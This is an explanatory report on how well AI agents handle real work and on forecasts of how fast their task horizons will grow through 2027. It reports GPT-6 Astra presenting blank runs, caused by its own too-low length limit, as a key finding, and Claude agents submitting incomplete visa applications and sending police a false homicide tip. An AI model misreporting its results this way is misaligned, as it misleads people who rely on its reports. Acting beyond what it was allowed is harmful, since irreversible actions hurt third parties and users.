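One failure shows why such work still needs an expert to check it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the blank answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the finished report might well have believed it. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics style but still produced a chart crammed with information, whereas Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one.

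*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which tested six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking an agent to review its own draft would not have caught these faults.

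No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chooses the tasks. It had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops each task once agents can do it will always contain only tasks they fail. The scores also cover only a few kinds of work at one research organisation. Even so, the 17-point gap between two models that roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index is hard to dismiss.

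### Judgment, and code that people would accept

The models Epoch AI tested did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgment. METR found the same pattern. For the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. Its researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

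Models are improving at this work, though it is hard to tell how fast. METR rates evaluation designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", and those by models from a year ago as "clearly below the bar". Two verbal grades are too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects it to stay hard to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, was not surprised by the weak results and welcomed the move to more creative tests.

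A lack of judgment can also go unnoticed in programming, where the scores look best. METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. The tests check only whether a change works, while maintainers also care whether it fits the rest of the code and whether others can understand it. Claude Opus 5's score of 97% on SWE-bench Verified is therefore not the share of its patches that a project would accept. A rejected patch may need only a small revision, though.

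### Personal agents

Most people who delegate tasks to agents are not AI researchers, and far less is known about how well agents serve them. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December. Operator cost ten times as much at its launch. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through the accounts a user connects, without waiting for a request.

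On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is rapid adoption, but the number of accounts doesn't measure how many errands Muse has completed. Some of those people will have tried the agent once, and others may use it mainly to ask questions.

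Measuring a success rate for personal agents would require a record of what each user wanted and whether the agent did it. OpenAI can approximate this for its researchers because it can check whether a program runs. A dinner reservation at the wrong branch of a restaurant, however, looks like a success in the logs, and the user may not discover the mistake until that evening. Most personal errands are short, so agents should do better on them than on a researcher's four-hour tasks. But users are also less likely to check the results, and emails and payments are harder to undo than changes to code.

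## How fast agents may improve, and how past forecasts fared

If METR's recent trend continues, the best agents will reach a 50% time horizon of 200 hours, or five working weeks, around July 2027. Forecasters disagree about whether the trend will continue. Past forecasts for 2025 mostly overestimated agents slightly, while those for 2026 mostly underestimated them.

### An essay from 2022

*The Near Future of AI is Action-Driven*, an essay from late 2022, predicted that the most exciting uses of language models would be as agents. In its main example, a customer wants to cancel a meal-kit order. The model looks up the company's policy, which allows cancellation up to three days before shipping. It then looks up the shipping date, runs a line of Python to find that only two days remain, and passes the case to a human.

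According to the essay, this was "not 10 year tech" and might already work with off-the-shelf tools. It predicted surprising and useful applications within months.

The essay was right about the design. It described ReAct's loop with more tools, and suggested that the best results would come from reinforcement learning on a measured outcome. But its forecast was about two years too early. Auto-GPT mostly got stuck in 2023, and in 2024 GPT-4o was still unreliable on τ-bench's shop requests, which resemble the meal-kit example. Leading models now handle most of them correctly on the first attempt. The essay gave no success rates, so its forecast can't be graded more exactly.

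### Forecasts for 2025

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 and 80% in early 2026. Simular's agent scored 72.6% in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on a corrected version of the benchmark by June 2026. Agents therefore reached both forecast scores later than expected, but only by months.

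Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the people behind the scenario, graded the rest of it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. The scenario predicted that the best agents would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score then was 74.5%. Its revenue forecast for OpenAI was closer, at $18 billion a year compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. It also correctly predicted that personal assistants would ask users to confirm purchases and would struggle to become popular in 2025.

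Its forecast of time horizons is harder to grade because the result depends on which curve is used. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the group's April 2025 model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group published, which contained an error.

Other forecasts for 2025 were also too high. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, forecasters predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon could reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of less than four hours. The first model above eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6, came about six months later.

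### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised that estimate a little in case the faster recent trend was real.

Seven weeks later, in March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. Faisal reports that the best models reached about a working week in November. If that means 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the result is already at the top of the January range. The March guess may turn out too high, because at a doubling time of 3.6 months, 40 hours in November becomes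 only about 50 by the end of December. However, models newer than GPT-6 Astra may already be above that trend.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers should have taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

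Most members of a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025 expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It reached three hours in April 2026. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which seems about right. Forecasts for mathematics were further off. Todd expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and they scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

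| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | OSWorld: 65% by mid-2025 | 72.6% by December 2025 | Up to six months too fast |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high by 10.5 points |
| 2025 survey | SWE-bench Verified: 88% by end of 2025 | 81% | Too high by 7 points |
| Most of Todd's panel | 80% horizon: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Eight months too slow |
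| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% horizon: 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too low by a factor of 1.7 |

Todd and Cotra both made forecasts that were too cautious. Progress had sped up in 2024, but nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so both chose a number between the old trend and the new one. Pimpale and colleagues were also too cautious, at least about agents with simple scaffolds.

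Most of the large underestimates in Todd's results concern benchmarks with checkable answers, where training works best. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

### Extending the trend to 2027

The simplest forecast assumes that the horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here h₀ is today's horizon, t is the number of months from now, and d is the doubling time. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in late November 2026. The first three doubling times are the lower end, central estimate and upper end from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, and the last is from the long-run trend since 2019.

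| Doubling time | February 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 | 200 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | 108 h | 290 h | 2,100 h | Mid-April 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 71 h | 127 h | 403 h | End of July 2027 |
| 4.9 months | 61 h | 93 h | 218 h | End of October 2027 |
| 7 months | 54 h | 72 h | 131 h | End of March 2028 |

Going from 40 to 200 hours takes log₂(200/40) ≈ 2.3 doublings, or 8.4 months at the central rate. That agrees with METR's naive extrapolation, which reaches 200-hour tasks in July 2027.

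The uncertainty grows quickly. A doubling time of 2.1 months gives a horizon 1.8 times as long as a doubling time of 4.9 months does in February, 3.1 times as long by May, and almost ten times as long by November. The two November horizons are 2,100 hours, a full working year, and 218 hours, less than six working weeks, and both are consistent with METR's data.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would move the date when horizons reach 200 hours by just over a month. Errors in the human completion times matter more. ErnestScribbler estimated that they could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would move the date by about four months at the central rate. If both the starting point and the doubling time are at their extremes, the date could fall anywhere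 from the end of January 2027 to the end of April 2028.

The formula also assumes that tasks keep getting harder at the same rate as they get longer. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes, and there are few measurements above 16 hours to show whether it holds there.

### The case for slower growth

The best argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning gave agents a temporary boost. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning. Raising that share to 50% would increase reinforcement learning computation fiftyfold without any new chips. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training computation, which has historically grown three- to fourfold a year.

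On this view, the doubling time should return to about seven months once the shift is complete, but agents would keep their gains. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months produce a horizon about 11 times as long as two years of doubling every seven months, so agents would be about two years ahead of the slower trend.

The argument fits Epoch AI's finding that the acceleration was clearest in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest. Some who made the argument expected growth to begin slowing in 2026, but the November update still gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. That figure comes from a fit over several years, which could hide a recent slowdown. From Opus 4.6 in February to Astra by November, the horizon grew from about 12 to 40 hours, doubling at least every five months. The 12-hour and 40-hour estimates come from different sets of tasks and are too uncertain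 to show whether growth has slowed.

Obtaining rewards for training is another limit on progress, especially for tasks like choosing a research direction, where Newsroom America notes that success takes a long time to confirm. Training on longer tasks is also more expensive, because the model does far more work for each reward.

Cost can limit the use of agents even for tasks they can do. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0 and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. At that price, a company would save money only if the person cost more than about $220 an hour, even before paying someone to find the failures.

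Finally, progress on real work may lag behind progress on benchmarks. Naam countered the long extrapolations with OpenAI's records, which suggest that the 80% horizon on its researchers' tasks barely changed between March and October. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a programming study in which agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it. Faster agents would leave more code waiting for review.

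### The case for faster growth

Developers have more computing power every year, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the growth in training computation to slow.

More computing capacity lets agents reason longer, use more subagents and practice more during training. It can't explain the whole trend, because agents' time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, while computing budgets have grown only three- to fourfold.

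Cotra argues that long horizons might matter more than the chart suggests, because longer projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but they can split a month-long project fairly well, and they can nearly always split one that takes years. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But agents are cheap and persistent enough to write far more documentation than a human team would, which might make projects easier to divide.

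The most important argument for faster progress is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced on schedule that it had reached the first goal, by its own definition. The second is much harder, because a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on.

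### The AI Futures Project's November update

The strongest published evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though no figure from 1.3 to 3 times would have surprised it. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

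Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches taking 80% of the acceleration on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the two ends of METR's range. Speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

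If agents would otherwise double their horizon every 3.6 months, progress 1.7 times as fast would shorten that to 2.1 months, the lower end of METR's interval. The 3.6-month figure presumably already includes some of this speed-up, so the real effect should be smaller.

The AI Futures Project now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the best human research team without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They reached their date for the superhuman researcher by several routes:

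| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of "research taste", or skill at choosing promising research | July or September 2027 |
| Rising speed-up per point of capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in employees' reported productivity gain | Mid-2028 |

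The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods rely on METR's estimate or on reports from employees. The February date is especially fragile. Even in the most aggressive version of the group's earlier model, fewer than 4% of runs reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and filtering discards the rest. When Lifland and colleagues also required the remaining runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They say they wrote the update quickly and reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong.

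The group's dates have moved a lot this year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also began to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Until November, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

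### What critics of the update dispute

Outsiders can't check the 1.7-fold figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence includes a chart of AECI, a benchmark measure for Anthropic's models, which shows progress about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI probably caused much of this speedup but has no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

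dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew that chart and suggested another reading. Scores may have jumped once with the larger Mythos model and then grown 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's assessment argues against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by milder acceleration. If AI caused 80% of a 1.63-fold acceleration, its contribution would be about 1.5-fold. That is still substantial, but further from what the early 2027 dates require.

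Naam objects that such forecasts are based on benchmarks that don't resemble real work, and calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects to double its pace of progress. The models also did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations, which is some evidence against the forecast because designing such tests is part of a researcher's job.

The update is a good reason to take a doubling time below 3.6 months seriously. But it is weak evidence for any particular month in 2027, because the group's central input could be as low as 1.2 and its model failed to predict that input three months earlier.

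### Short documents and web errands in the next year

Most short errands take minutes, so a 200-hour horizon matters less to them than a falling error rate. Hamilton's curve from the section on errors gives a rough idea of how the two are related. If the horizon becomes g times as long and the shape of the curve stays the same, the success rate s on a given task becomes

new success rate = s^(1/g^κ)

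The table uses a κ of 0.6 and asks what an agent's success rate would be in November 2027.

| Success rate today | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 97% |

Someone who delegates 20 errands a week to an agent with a 90% success rate would see failures fall from two a week to one a week on the slow trend, or one every two weeks on the fast trend. Neither failure rate is low enough for errands where a mistake is expensive. The estimate assumes that agents improve as fast at errands as at METR's tasks, which OpenAI's records give reason to doubt.

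Agents should succeed most often on well-specified work. They already score 98% on short tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, so they should be dependable at filling in a known form or updating a table when the user has tried that task before. Documents that require finding the right facts in many files, or deciding what a client needs, will probably improve but still need an editor.

For documents, the time experts spend checking the work will limit the savings more than the agent's skill will. In the GDPval calculation, a model with GPT-5.2 Pro's success rate of 74% would make the expert about 1.8 times as fast. A perfect model would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast if checking still took 109 minutes. Users will get larger gains on documents they can check quickly, such as a table with the source beside each number.

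Running an agent will often cost little. GPT-6.1 Terra completed office tasks in a browser for about $0.17 per attempt, which is usually less than the cost of five minutes of a person's time to check the result. Longer tasks with hundreds of screenshots can still cost tens of dollars. Agents that use code will keep an advantage wherever a website or program allows them to use it.

Agents need a different kind of supervision when they run errands on the web than when they write documents, because some web actions can't be undone. In October, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.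 We can't tell from these cases how often such errors happen, but they could still do harm even if agents succeeded more often on average. Users will probably still need to approve payments, messages and official forms through 2027, even if they stop watching the steps in between.

### Results that would show each view wrong

Several measurements should distinguish fast growth from slow growth by November 2027. The limits for METR's horizon come from the extrapolation above. The limits for OpenAI's records come from applying the same doubling times to the horizon estimated from its October success rates. The limits for OSWorld 2.0 were set by judgment.

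| Measure | Latest result | Against fast growth | Against slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | About 40 h | Below 130 h | Above 400 h |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, without help | 46% | Below 65% | Above 80% |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 41.7% (modified tasks) | Below 55% | Above 80% |

If METR's horizon passes 400 hours while OpenAI's success rate stays near 50%, that would support Naam's view that benchmark results and performance on real work are diverging. In that case, neither simple trend would be a good guide for someone with work to delegate. If both measures rise quickly, the idea that reinforcement learning gave only a temporary boost will be hard to defend.

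The AI Futures Project has made the riskiest forecast, which will be wrong if companies still need human researchers to choose and judge their experiments at the end of 2027. People who doubt that agents can reliably complete short errands would be wrong if an independent test with human graders found that agents succeeded 99% of the time on unfamiliar websites and made no unapproved payments or submissions. Measuring that rate with any confidence would take at least several hundred errands, and the graders would have to check every action the agent took as well as the final result.
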